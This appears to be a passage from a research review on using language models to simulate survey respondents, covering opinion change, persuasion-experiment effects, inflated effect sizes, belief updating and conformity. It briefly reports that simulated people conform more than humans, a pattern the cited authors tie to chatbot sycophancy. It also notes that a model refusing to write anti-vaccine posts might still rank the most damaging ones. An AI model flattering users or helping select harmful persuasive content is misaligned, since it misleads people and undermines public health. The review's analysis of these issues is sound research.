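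The personas' answer distributions were closest to the real ones on family and household, politics and values, and religion and ethnicity, and further off on personality, leisure and social life. Jia and colleagues suggest that background facts reveal much about family life, and that political and religious views tend to be stable. If so, the simulation did best partly on topics where old information was least likely to be out of date. Individual predictions were worst on questions that divided people and for people who gave unusual answers.

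The answers came later, but the test still predicted a person's opinion at one time rather than a change in it. The one-off questions were new to the respondents. LISS repeats its core questions, but the personas for that test drew only on one-off surveys, so they left out the person's previous answers to the core questions. This is a reasonable test of whether a model can infer one opinion from others. It doesn't show whether the model can predict when an opinion will change, because the model isn't given the person's earlier answer to the same question.

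The study has no baseline that repeats earlier answers or picks the most common one. Jia and colleagues excluded baselines that need human answers to the target questions, because a researcher replacing a survey wouldn't have those answers. That is a good reason to leave out the most common answer in 2023, but not a person's own answer from an earlier core survey, which the researcher would already have. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether 53% is better or worse than assuming that nobody changed their answer.

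The profiles may also have obscured signs of change, because the prompt asked GPT-5.4 to extract "stable behavioral patterns" and tendencies that hold across questions. If someone's earlier answers moved gradually to the right, such a profile could easily reduce that movement to a fixed moderate position.

Researchers could use the same data to test directly whether models predict change. They could include a person's previous core answer in the persona, ask for the 2023 answer, and report accuracy separately for people who switched and people who didn't. A third wave would help identify which switches lasted.

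Models can also be trained on many waves, but the scores published so far are of little use for judging how well they predict change. In *Semantic Embedding and Synthetic Augmentation for Longitudinal Survey Prediction (Student Abstract)*, Rezvani, Hyk and colleagues (2026) trained a network related to Kim and Lee's on 15 waves of vaccination surveys. The network uses the meaning of questions to fill in missing answers and to connect questions whose wording changed between waves. They report a strong improvement in connecting reworded questions, but no measure of how well the network predicts people's changes of mind.

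### Dates and events across sixteen waves

If models do adjust a person's answers to the time, telling them the date should improve their predictions. Zhang and Ma tested this with COVID-Dynamic, a US study that surveyed the same people 16 times between April 2020 and January 2021. This period included the first months of the pandemic, the Black Lives Matter protests and a presidential election. The main sample was 1,177 people who had completed at least eight of the surveys.

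For each wave, they built a persona from the person's demographic details and answers to some of that wave's questionnaires, including those on the pandemic and the protests. The model then predicted the person's other answers in the same wave, so the outcome was again a level. The persona did not include any answers the person had given to the target questions in earlier waves.

In the most detailed test, Zhang and Ma used the wave of 8 August 2020 and varied the prompt in 12 ways. Some versions gave the correct date, a summary of the pandemic at that time, or both. Others gave a past or future date and described an invented "BEIGUO pandemic". Accuracy hardly changed for three of the four models.

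| Model | Accuracy across the 12 prompts |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.765–0.770 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.767–0.771 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.784–0.788 |

The fourth model, gpt-oss-120b, did worse with invented events and past dates, scoring 0.736 to 0.749. Zhang and Ma then ran DeepSeek V4-Flash on all 16 waves, with and without the date and a summary of the pandemic. Neither addition consistently improved accuracy or correlations.

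The models could usually identify the date and events when asked, so they had usually processed the information. Zhang and Ma conclude that it carried little weight when the models answered as a particular person. Another possibility is that it added little to what the persona already contained. Someone's answers about the pandemic in August 2020 already reflect what was happening that month, so a persona that includes those answers is current even if the date isn't given.

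The simulated answers could also have changed while accuracy stayed similar, by moving towards some people's real answers and away from others'. As with the cybersecurity surveys, similar accuracy in every wave doesn't show that a simulation follows change. A more direct test would keep the persona from April, change only the date and events, and compare each twin's change in answers with the real person's.

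### The direction and size of daily changes

*Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (Vaid and Whillans, 2026) comes closer to scoring change, though in workplace moods and attitudes instead of political opinions. Its benchmark, PsyDyBench, follows 300 fictional employees over six workdays. There are no real answers to check individual predictions against, so Vaid and Whillans compare the simulated data with averages and correlations from published research.

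One model described each employee and wrote a story about each of their days, based on randomly generated facts about that day. Other models then read these texts and, in the role of the employee, rated their work engagement, creativity, trust in their team, and psychological safety, meaning confidence that the team tolerates interpersonal risks. Vaid and Whillans tried 36 models, 34 of which produced complete data.

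In part of their analysis, Vaid and Whillans measure change by subtracting an employee's own average from each day's rating, and they do the same for the facts about the day. The correlation between the two shows whether, for example, a person is less engaged than usual on days when their workload is heavier than usual. The employees answered the same questions every day, but the prompt included only that day's story, not the previous ratings.

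The direction of these relations matched published research in 72.6% of cases, where chance would give 50%, but the relations were much weaker. The simulated correlations were around 0.05, while those in human studies range from 0.20 to 0.70. The day's facts therefore account for about 0.25% of daily variation in the simulation (the square of the correlation) and between 4% and 49% among people.

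The models did better on the total amount of variation. In 26 of the 34 simulated populations, the split between lasting differences among people and daily ups and downs was close to the human one. But the prompt included each employee's usual rating and typical range, which partly explains the match. The typical daily fluctuation still differed from the human norm by a factor of 1.04 to 1.53, depending on the model, and larger models were not reliably better. Even where the fluctuations were about the right size, the weak correlations mean that the day's events influenced them too little.

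The stories may explain the weak correlations. All the rating models read the same stories, so if the writing model had toned down a bad day, every rating model would have underestimated its effect. Random inconsistency in the ratings doesn't explain the weak correlations, because repeated ratings of the same stories had a reliability of 0.97. Vaid and Whillans also point out that the four states vary little from day to day within a person. When they switched to exhaustion, fatigue and flow, which vary more, the correlations rose from 0.023 to between 0.058 and 0.075, still well below the human range.

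## Average effects in persuasion experiments

Simulated people usually react too strongly to persuasive messages, whereas Vaid and Whillans's simulated employees reacted too weakly to the events of their day. Researchers can tell because they have tested many messages in randomised experiments with real people, which separate the effect of a message from everything else that could change people's answers.

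In a randomised persuasion experiment, people are randomly assigned to a treatment group, which reads a message, or a control group, which doesn't. Without the message, the two groups would have given similar answers on average, so the difference between their averages estimates the treatment effect. If average support for a carbon tax is 54 out of 100 in the treatment group and 50 in the control group, the estimated effect is 4 points. To compare experiments that use different scales, researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD) of the answers, which measures how much they vary. With an SD of 25 points, an effect of 4 points is 0.16 SD.

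### Simulating both groups

To simulate a persuasion experiment, a researcher gives the model a persona, then the message, then the survey question. For the control group, the researcher leaves out the message. As with real participants, the average effect is the treatment group's average answer minus the control group's.

A real person can be in only one group, but a simulated one can be in both. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025), which concerns people's expectations about prices, writes the effect on simulated person i as

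τᵢ = g(1, xᵢ) − g(0, xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the persona, g is the model's answer, and 1 or 0 indicates whether the prompt includes the treatment. The average of τᵢ over all personas is the simulated treatment effect. Because the same personas appear in both groups, chance differences between the groups add no noise, so a fairly small simulation can give a very precise estimate, though it may still be wrong.

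Adding a message to the prompt can also change what kind of person the model simulates. If the persona has little detail, a leaflet about climate policy may lead the model to assume a reader who follows politics, so the prompts with and without the leaflet describe different people. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, reduced this risk by giving each persona a real respondent's answers from before the treatment.

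As with simulated trends, the errors in the two averages cancel only if they are equal. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a case where the model's errors average zero overall but differ between two groups. If simulated answers are too high by δ/2 in one group and too low by δ/2 in the other, the estimated difference between the groups is off by δ. With errors of two points each way, a true effect of 4 points can appear as 8. On a 100-point scale, where simulated answers often miss individuals by 20 points or more, a two-point error would be hard to notice by checking individual answers.

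### Seventy survey experiments

Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues published the largest test of this method in Nature in 2026. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 experimental effects. The original researchers had preregistered every experiment, committing to a plan before seeing the data. Without preregistration, published research tends to overrepresent large effects.

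Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 answer as a representative sample of Americans under each experimental condition and calculated effects from the differences between conditions. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. Shao and colleagues reanalysed the released data and found a correlation of 0.81 across 156 effects that the original authors had hypothesised in 51 of the experiments.

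GPT-4 could have learned some of these results from its training text. But the correlation remained high for studies that had not been published or posted by its training cutoff, so memorisation can't explain most of its success. Openly available models also did well, so the finding doesn't depend on one company's product.

The researchers also asked people to forecast the results. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled human forecasts, which are hard to beat because averaging many guesses cancels out individual mistakes. The 2024 preprint by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, made the slightly stronger claim that GPT-4 equalled or surpassed human forecasters. Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology notes in an article on the published study that combining the model's predictions with human ones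 worked better than using either alone. People and the model must therefore make partly different mistakes.

A second archive held 15 megastudies with 606 effects. A megastudy tests many interventions at once, usually on the same outcome, such as whether people get vaccinated. The correlations were lower in this archive but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters.

A drop of this kind is not surprising, because a model can score well across 70 unrelated experiments by distinguishing those with big effects from those with tiny ones. The interventions in a megastudy are often similar and their effects differ little, so the model has less to distinguish and sampling noise matters more. The weaker megastudy results are the relevant ones for someone choosing among ten slogans for a single campaign, since that person faces the same problem.

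According to Bickley, the model was broadly accurate across demographic groups but more accurate for white and Republican samples. All 70 experiments were American surveys, so they don't test how well the method works in other countries.

### Inflated effects

A correlation shows whether larger predictions go with larger real effects, but not whether the predictions are the right size. If four messages have true effects of 1, 2, 3 and 4 points and a simulation predicts 5, 10, 15 and 20, the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is five times too large.

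| | True effect | Simulated effect | Error of the simulation | Error of predicting no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Message B | 2 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Message C | 3 | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| Message D | 4 | 20 | 16 | 4 |

The correlation between the simulated and actual effects is 1, but the simulation gets the size of every effect wrong. Its average error is 10 points, whereas predicting no effect for every message would give an average error of 2.5 points.

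In a persuasion experiment, the no-change baseline predicts an effect of zero, so its error equals the size of the true effect. If a simulation multiplies every true effect by k, its error is |k − 1| times that size. A simulation that overstates effects therefore beats the baseline only if it overstates them by less than a factor of two.

GPT-4 was close to that limit. Bickley estimates that it overstated effects by around a factor of two. Shao and colleagues found that its predictions for the 156 effects had a mean squared error only 10% lower than predicting zero for all of them. When they rescaled the predictions for each study by a factor estimated from the other studies, the error was 66% lower than predicting zero. GPT-4's predictions evidently contained a lot of information about which effects were larger, but the raw numbers were nearly useless as estimates of size. The rescaling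 requires results from similar human experiments. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) develops more general ways of combining model-generated and human data.

A newer model and much richer personas did not remove the inflation. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations of 1,052 individual Americans. The current version of the paper uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer had talked to each participant for about two hours about their life and views. The participants had also completed surveys and taken part in five experiments from a large replication project, including one on how a person's perceived intentions affect blame and another on how fairness affects emotions. Not all of these experiments tested persuasion, but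 the effects are calculated in the same way.

| Information in the persona | Median factor by which simulated effects exceeded real ones |
|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 8.2 |
| Short self-description | 5.8 |
| Survey answers | 5.5 |
| Interview | 5.2 |
| Interview and survey answers | 4.9 |

Across the five experiments, simulated and real effects correlated at between 0.91 and 0.94 for the four richer kinds of persona. The real effects ranged from 0.04 to 0.90 SD, and with only five experiments, a single large effect can produce a correlation that high. Park and colleagues caution against generalising from so few experiments.

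Inflated effects can lead to a false conclusion, as in the experiment with the smallest effect. Among people, the effect was 0.04 SD and not statistically significant. Simulations with demographic personas produced a significant effect of 0.23 SD, and those with personas based on survey answers produced a significant effect in the opposite direction, −0.16 SD. Only simulations with the two kinds of persona that included the interview also produced no clear effect.

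Richer personas more clearly improved predictions of individuals' answers. On GSS questions, accuracy rose from 60.4% with demographic facts to 72.8% with interviews and surveys. When people were asked again two weeks later, they matched their own answers 79.5% of the time. A simulation can therefore predict a person's opinions fairly well and still overstate by several times how much a treatment changes them.

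Part of the inflation comes from dividing effects by the SD of simulated answers, which makes the effects look bigger when those answers vary too little. On the GSS questions, answers from demographic personas had only 70% of the human SD. The same ratio in the experiments would multiply effects by 1/0.7, or about 1.4. That is far less than 8.2, so most of the inflation must come from something else. One possibility, which these studies didn't test, is that a model gives a message more weight than a person who skims it between other tasks, because the message takes up much of a short prompt.

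### Effects that are too small

Shao and colleagues found a case where dividing simulated effects by a fixed factor, to correct for overstatement, would make them less accurate. They used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to reconstruct an experiment with 4,003 Americans. Participants in the treatment group learned that 79% of Americans think people in the United States should try to fight global warming. Afterwards, participants answered questions about what they thought others believed and whether they intended to express their own views publicly.

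| | Effect among people | Effect in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about what others think | 0.351 SD | 0.065 SD |
| Intention to speak out | 0.007 SD | 0.028 SD |

The message corrected people's beliefs about one another but had almost no effect on what they intended to do. In the simulation, beliefs changed only a fifth as much as they did in real people. All five models that answered these questions underestimated the effect on beliefs, and at least one predicted a change in the wrong direction.

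The people Sonnet simulated revised their beliefs by more when they had underestimated public support by more, and this relationship was nearly as strong as among real people. So Sonnet did respond sensibly to the message, even though the average effect was weak. It isn't clear why beliefs moved so little, or how a researcher could have known beforehand that this simulation would understate an effect when other simulations overstate effects.

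*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) similarly found that models without extra training could recover whether an effect existed and in which direction, but not reliably how large it was or how much it varied between groups.

### What a match with a known effect proves

Researchers usually validate a simulation by using it to rerun an experiment whose result is known. A formal version is an equivalence test, in which the researcher chooses a margin, such as 0.10 SD, and the simulation passes if its effect is clearly within that distance of the human one. Shao and colleagues point out that many human effects are so small that a simulation that always predicts zero effect would also pass.

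Let b be the human effect, SE its standard error and δ the margin. Predicting zero passes whenever

|b| + 1.645 × SE < δ

For the intention to speak out, b was 0.007 and SE was 0.028, so the left-hand side is 0.053, below the margin of 0.10. This can be calculated before running any simulations. Two open models, Qwen and Gemma, passed the test on this question even though they predicted an effect with the wrong sign. Sonnet passed on three of four such targets from two experiments, and a prediction of zero passed on all four.

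In the same check on the 70 experiments, with a margin of 0.20 SD, GPT-4 passed on 58 of the 156 effects, fewer than the 72 on which predicting zero passed. Predicting zero also passed on 42 of the 58 effects where GPT-4 did.

The other 16 are good evidence for the model. On these, a prediction of zero failed and GPT-4's prediction passed, which a model that didn't respond to the treatments would be expected to do only about 1.6 times by chance. The evidence is less clear when counting only whether each effect is statistically significant. Always predicting "not significant" was right for 93 of the 156 effects, and GPT-4 was right for 91 or 110, depending on how Shao and colleagues calculated its uncertainty.

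Small human experiments can't validate a simulation either. An independent comparison can pass only if the margin δ exceeds 1.645 × SE. A human experiment with two equal groups therefore needs about 540 people per group for a margin of 0.10 SD and about 136 for 0.20 SD, no matter how many people are simulated.

### Why realistic answers are weak evidence

Researchers usually use simulation because no human experiment exists. They can still check whether the simulated answers resemble real people's answers, and many take a close match as a sign that the simulated effects will be accurate too. Li and Ji (2026) tested this assumption in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* by measuring both the match and the accuracy of the effects on the same simulated answers.

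Li and Ji used an experiment on climate change with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Each participant was in a control group or received one of 11 interventions, such as reading a statement of the scientific consensus or writing a letter to future generations. The outcomes were belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and performance on a task that led to up to eight trees being planted. They put all three outcomes on a scale from 0 to 100.

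GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku each simulated every participant. Each persona included the participant's age, gender, country, education, political views, household possessions and estimate of how many climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Li and Ji measured realism as the average distance between a simulated answer and the real person's answer. They measured the error in effects as the distance between the simulated and observed treatment effects for each country, intervention and outcome. For comparison, they fitted two ordinary regression models to real answers.

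| | Average error in individual answers | Average error in treatment effects |
|---|---|---|
| Three language models | 24.3–26.1 points | 8.7–9.4 points |
| Two regression models | 23.0–23.7 points | 4.3–4.4 points |

By the first measure, the language models look almost as good as the regressions. By the second, they are about twice as bad.

Countries with more realistic answers did not have much more accurate effects. The rank correlation between the two kinds of error was 0.10. Noise in the human data may partly explain why the correlation was so weak. With 62 countries and 12 groups, the average country had only about 80 people per group. If answers have an SD of 30 points, chance alone would move the observed effects by almost 4 points on average, which is close to the regressions' entire error.

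The results on prompts are harder to attribute to noise. Li and Ji tried several prompts on the control group, as a researcher without experimental results would have to, and chose two to test fully. One showed the model the answers of six similar people from the same country and experimental group. For all three models, this made individual answers more realistic than any other method did. But it increased the error in treatment effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome, even though the examples for treated personas came from people who had received the same intervention. For Claude on the tree-planting task, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

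The other prompt asked the model to work out the person's values, beliefs and sense of obligation before answering. The realism of its answers was mixed, but it reduced the error in effects in eight of the nine combinations, to between 5.4 and 5.8 points overall. A researcher who picked the prompt with the most realistic answers would have chosen the first prompt, which usually increased that error.

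Behaviour was harder to simulate than attitudes. Among real participants, the correlation between belief in climate change and tree planting was only 0.11. In GPT-4o-mini's answers, it was 0.39 with the basic prompt and 0.75 with the values prompt. The model apparently predicted people's behaviour from their beliefs.

Li and Ji tested whether the content of the messages mattered by paraphrasing three interventions, removing their persuasive force or reversing it. Reversing the message on scientific consensus reduced the model's overestimate of the effect on belief by 4.5 points, so the simulated attitudes depended on what the message argued. The estimates for tree planting did not change in a consistent direction.

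Two more climate experiments, covering 12 and 27 countries, showed no consistent link between how realistic a model's answers were and how accurately it predicted effects. All three models were small and are now old, and all the experiments were about climate change, where attitudes and behaviour may differ unusually widely. Larger models may have smaller errors. But inferring accurate effects from realistic answers is a problem with any model, because a check on the control group alone contains no information about how the treatment group will respond.

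### Training on past experiments

Researchers can train a model on the results of earlier experiments instead of relying on a general-purpose chatbot. For *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) built SocSci210, a dataset of 2.9 million individual answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. They used it to fine-tune open models, which means they continued the models' training on these specialised examples.

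Socrates-Qwen-14B, the best model in its study, matched the distributions of human answers 36% better in experiments that were entirely absent from its training. This is useful because a researcher testing a new message is always running an experiment the model hasn't seen. The result also suggests that experiments on different subjects have something in common that a model can learn.

However, the 36% gain refers to distributions of answers, so it measures realism. A model could achieve much of this gain by learning how people use survey scales, such as how often they choose the extremes. That would improve the treatment and control groups equally without making the difference between them more accurate. Training on both groups at least shows the model how small most real effects are, which prompting alone doesn't. A separate test comparing predicted effects with real ones is needed to establish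 whether this reduces inflation.

### Forecasting the effect directly

Researchers who want only the average effect can describe the experiment to a model and ask for the result, without simulating people. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) tried this with one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the real effects, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 human experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5.

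In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) ran a much broader test using preregistered studies whose results first became public in 2026. The models' training data ended before the results came out, so the models couldn't have memorised them. The forecasts covered 889 effects from 39 papers, or 673 from 33 papers after screening.

The best model's median error was 0.054 SD. Its average error was higher, at 0.093 SD, because a minority of forecasts missed by a lot. Unlike GPT-4's raw simulated effects, these forecasts did substantially better than predicting zero, and better than predicting the average effect in other papers from the same period.

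This fits the results on loneliness and on survey percentages, where models usually did better when asked about a whole group than when simulating its members. It doesn't prove that direct forecasts beat simulated respondents, because Vivalt studied different experiments with newer models and did not simulate anyone. A direct forecast, like asking for percentages, also can't show how one person's views develop after reading an argument.

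### Whether the effect lasts

All the effects described so far come from questions asked soon after the treatment. A campaign or a government usually cares about opinion weeks later, by which time people may have forgotten the message or heard opposing arguments. Experimenters measure how much of the effect lasts by asking both groups again. If a message immediately raises average support from 40 to 46, and the two groups are three points apart a month later, half the effect remains.

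People can stay persuaded after the survey ends. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby (2018) had Americans read newspaper opinion pieces. The pieces moved average answers by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the effects were still present a month later.

No published simulation appears to reproduce how experimental effects fade over time. Park and colleagues questioned their participants again after two weeks, but they used the second round to measure how consistently people answer.

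Simulating how an effect fades is also difficult because language models don't gradually forget a message between prompts. If the researcher leaves the message in the prompt and changes the date, the full text is still there when the model answers. If the researcher removes it, the simulated person gets the same prompt as the control group. In the example above, the first method would tend to keep support at 46 and the second would return it to 40. A researcher could get 43 by replacing the message with a vague summary, but the choice of summary would then determine how much of the effect remains.

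A fair test would compare the share of the effect that remains in human and simulated participants at each of several follow-ups. The simulation would also need a rule for what participants remember, chosen before anyone looked at the human results.

### Ranking messages and planning experiments

The evidence is good enough to support choosing which messages to test on people. Correlations are hard to interpret in practice, but if predicted and real effects jointly follow a normal distribution, a correlation of r puts a random pair in the right order with probability

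½ + arcsin(r)/π

with the angle in radians. For the correlation of 0.81 on GPT-4's predictions, this is 80%. At a correlation of 0.4, it would be 63%. So a team with fifty draft messages could use a simulation to discard the least promising and then run an experiment on the rest. Mistakes at this stage are fairly cheap, since the experiment will expose a bad message, though it can't rescue a good one that the team has already thrown away.

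Researchers also use pilot studies to find confusing wording or see which outcomes a treatment might affect, and simulation can supplement these studies. Ashokkumar and colleagues assessed simulation for piloting, selecting interventions and identifying effects that need replication, and they surveyed 460 social scientists about likely uses and risks. One risk is that models can also rank harmful messages by their likely effect. Bickley describes a test of whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get vaccinated against COVID. A model that refuses to write such posts might still help someone choose the most damaging ones.

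Simulations are less reliable for estimating how far opinion will move, and for anything that depends on that estimate, such as the number of participants an experiment needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 SD at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 1,570 people in each group. If a simulation overestimates the effect as 0.2 SD, the researcher will calculate that about 390 per group are enough. The chance of detecting the true effect with 390 per group is only 29%, so the researcher would probably conclude that an effective message does nothing.

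## How individuals update after reading arguments

A randomised experiment can show that a message moved a group's average opinion by four points, but not which people changed their views. To study individuals, researchers therefore ask each person the same question before and after reading the message, and subtract the first answer from the second to get that person's belief update.

This design lets researchers pair each participant with a simulated counterpart that is given the same arguments, then compare how much the two change their answers. However, the measured change also includes the ordinary variation in people's answers, and someone asked again after a few minutes may repeat the first answer just to be consistent.

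### The same comments for people and models

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 391 people in the UK about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football, and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. For each topic, participants gave their opinion on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", read three comments and answered again. The comments came from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Some sets leaned in favour, some against and some neither way.

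Six models then simulated each participant. Each persona contained demographic facts, scores from a short personality test, the person's familiarity with the topic and, most importantly, the person's real first answer. Each model read the same three comments and gave a second answer. The table compares these answers with the real ones across 1,173 pairs.

| Model | Average difference (human minus simulated) | Average size of error |
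|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.02 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.07 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.06 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Mini | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.12 | 0.90 |

Only Llama's average difference was statistically significant after correcting for testing six models. But errors in opposite directions cancel out in this average. GPT-5 Mini, for example, had the smallest average difference but the second-largest errors. Some differences also appeared when Pohl and colleagues analyzed topics and sets of comments separately, but disappeared when they pooled them.

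The no-change baseline repeats each person's first answer, so its average error here equals the average distance that people moved in either direction. Pohl and colleagues plot that distance but don't give the number, and their table of errors doesn't include the baseline. The baseline would beat all six models if people moved by less than 0.64 points on average, and lose to all six if they moved by more than 0.90. Without knowing the average distance, we can't tell from the errors whether any of the models predicted change.

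### Many small shifts instead of a few large ones

People kept their first answer much more often than the simulated participants did, but when they changed it, they tended to move further. The models' average shift was still slightly larger than the human one, because their many small shifts added up to more than people's fewer, larger ones.

| | How many of 100 change | Size of each change | Average shift |
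|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 3 points | 0.6 points |
| Simulation | 70 | 1 point | 0.7 points |

The average shifts are close, but more than three times as many people change their answers in the simulation. Even if its 70 changers include all 20 of the real ones, and it moves those 20 in the right direction, it is still two points off for each of them and one point off for each of the 50 people it moved by mistake. Its average error is then 0.9, compared with 0.6 for the no-change baseline.

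Most of the models also gave too many neutral second answers and too few strong ones. Pohl and colleagues tested successive versions of the open model OLMo 3 and found that assistant training did not consistently improve or worsen its performance on the task. In two other model families, errors generally fell as models got larger.

Wording had more influence on the simulated participants than on the real ones. Half the participants saw each statement in a negated form. Among real participants, support for basic income fell by 0.43 points when the statement was in favour of it and by 0.36 when it was against. In Gemini's simulation, the falls were 0.54 and 0.05. A researcher who used only the favourable wording would have concluded that the simulated participants reacted slightly too strongly, and one who used only the opposing wording that they hardly reacted at all.

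### Starting opinions

The models did much worse when they had to supply the first answer themselves. Given everything in the persona except that answer, all six produced opinion distributions that differed significantly from the real one, again with too few strong views. When they then updated these answers after reading the comments, their second answers were also significantly biased.

This shows that researchers can't rely on a demographic persona to provide the starting opinion. An error there matters most in simulations with many rounds, because each answer becomes the starting point for the next round. It doesn't show that the updating itself got worse, since a simulated person who starts one point too low and then moves exactly as the real person did will still end up one point too low.

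Leaving demographic facts and personality scores out of the persona had no consistent effect, as long as the model still had the person's first answer. In the three models that Pohl and colleagues tested this way, the average difference changed by less than 0.02 points. This comparison covers only overall bias, so the details may still have helped with some individuals. They probably didn't help much, because hardly any of them predicted how the real participants changed. The main predictors of change were the topic, the person's first answer and their familiarity with the topic.

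In some models, traits that had no clear effect among people predicted the simulated participants' opinion shifts. Agreeableness predicted shifts for Claude and Qwen, while ethnicity and education predicted them for GPT-5.2. With so many traits and models, a few such links would appear by chance, but a longer persona can add stereotypes as well as information.

Participants also ranked the three comments by how convincing they were. For each person and simulated counterpart, Pohl and colleagues measured agreement as

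τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite order) / all pairs

τ compares the order of each of the three pairs of comments, and is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The averages ranged from −0.04 to 0.02, no better than random rankings. This is partly because people disagreed about which comments were convincing, so no single ranking could have matched them all. The simulated participants disagreed much less. Each model ranked mostly the same comments highly whichever persona it was given, though these comments differed between models.

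### Conformity to other people's opinions

People in a discussion hear arguments and also see what others think. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) simulated an earlier experiment in which participants rated how far they believed a statement on a scale from 0 to 4, saw the ratings and reasons of several peers, and could then revise their own rating. The simulation covers 341 people who each completed three rounds on immigration or on oil and fuel, giving 1,023 cases. Twelve open models simulated these people using personas made of demographic facts and personality scores.

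Proma and colleagues measure social influence as the rank correlation between two differences:

social influence = corr(p − b₁, b₂ − b₁)

Here p is the average rating of the peers, b₁ is the participant's first rating and b₂ the second. A high value means that participants tended to raise their rating when their peers' average was much higher than their own, and to lower it when the average was lower. Among the real participants, the value was about 0.32.

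| Model family | Social influence, from smallest to largest model |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.49 (4B), 0.34 (27B) |
| Llama 3, 3.2 and 3.3 | 0.55 (3B), 0.50 (8B), 0.49 and 0.44 (both 70B) |
| gpt-oss | 0.53 (20B), 0.38 (120B) |
| Qwen3 | 0.50 (1.7B), −0.02 (4B), 0.38 (8B), 0.45 (32B) |

Eleven of the twelve models scored higher than people, eight of them significantly. Proma and colleagues conclude that models conform more than humans, and link this to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with whoever they are talking to. In three of the four model families, the larger models were closer to the human value, though still above it.

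The conclusion is plausible, but the measure can be high without any conformity. Both differences subtract the same first rating, so an unusually low b₁ makes both of them larger. Suppose p, b₁ and b₂ are unrelated numbers that all have the same variance, σ². The two differences then have a covariance of σ² and a variance of 2σ² each, which gives a correlation of

σ² / 2σ² = 0.5

A simulated person who ignored the peers and picked a new rating at random would therefore score about 0.5, as several of the models did. The models were not answering from scratch, because the second prompt included their first rating and the reason they had given for it. But Proma and colleagues ran them at a temperature of 1.2, which makes ratings noisier, and any noise in the first rating raises the score, for people as well as models.

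The models' starting points add to the problem, because the models had to invent them in this study too. The correlation between a model's first rating and the real person's was at most 0.31. Two thirds of the statements were false, and models that reason before answering rated them much lower than people did, with an average of 1.45 compared with 2.25. These models may have recognised the false statements. A simulated person who starts at 0 can only move up, which is likely to be towards the peers.

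Researchers could separate conformity from these effects by showing each simulated person the ratings of someone else's peers. If the shift relative to the original peers stayed just as strong, those peers' ratings would not be the cause. Starting every model from the real person's first rating, as Pohl and colleagues did, would also make the comparison with people fairer.

Finally, participants chose which peers to follow. The average rating of the peers a model chose correlated strongly with that of the peers the real person chose, partly because both chose from the same list. Real people tended to follow peers close to their own view, at an average distance of 0.95 points. The distance was larger for seven of the nine models that could complete this task, so their simulated people would have seen more disagreement in later rounds than real people did.

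### What changes minds on a debate forum

Users of the forum Change My View reply with a "delta" symbol when a comment has changed their view, whereas surveys rely on people to report small shifts on a scale. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used these symbols to build 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. Eight models read each post with one reply at a time, took the role of the person who wrote the post, and decided whether the reply had changed that person's view.

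Agreement with the real outcomes was slight. Chen and colleagues report it as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Half the replies had succeeded, so a model would have been right 50% of the time by chance or by never changing its mind. The models' agreement with people ranged from a kappa of 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5, so they were right roughly 54% to 59% of the time. They agreed more with one another, with kappas between 0.19 and 0.55.

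How easily the simulated writers changed their minds depended on the model and the prompt. They changed their minds after about 80% of replies with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but only about 33% with GLM-4.7. When Chen and colleagues instead asked the models to predict the writer's reaction as an outside observer, all eight models predicted fewer changes of mind. Gemini's rate fell to about 20% on the same posts and replies, while its overall accuracy hardly changed. The prompt can therefore largely determine how open a simulated person is to persuasion.

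To find out which features mattered, Chen and colleagues fitted one statistical model to the human outcomes and another to the pooled judgements of all eight language models. In the table, a value above 1 means a feature went with more persuasion, and a value below 1 with less.

| Feature | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reply | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links in the reply | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Reply uses different words from the post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
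| Confident words such as "certainly" in the reply | 1.07 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| "We" and "our" in the reply | 1.03 (not significant) | 0.90 |
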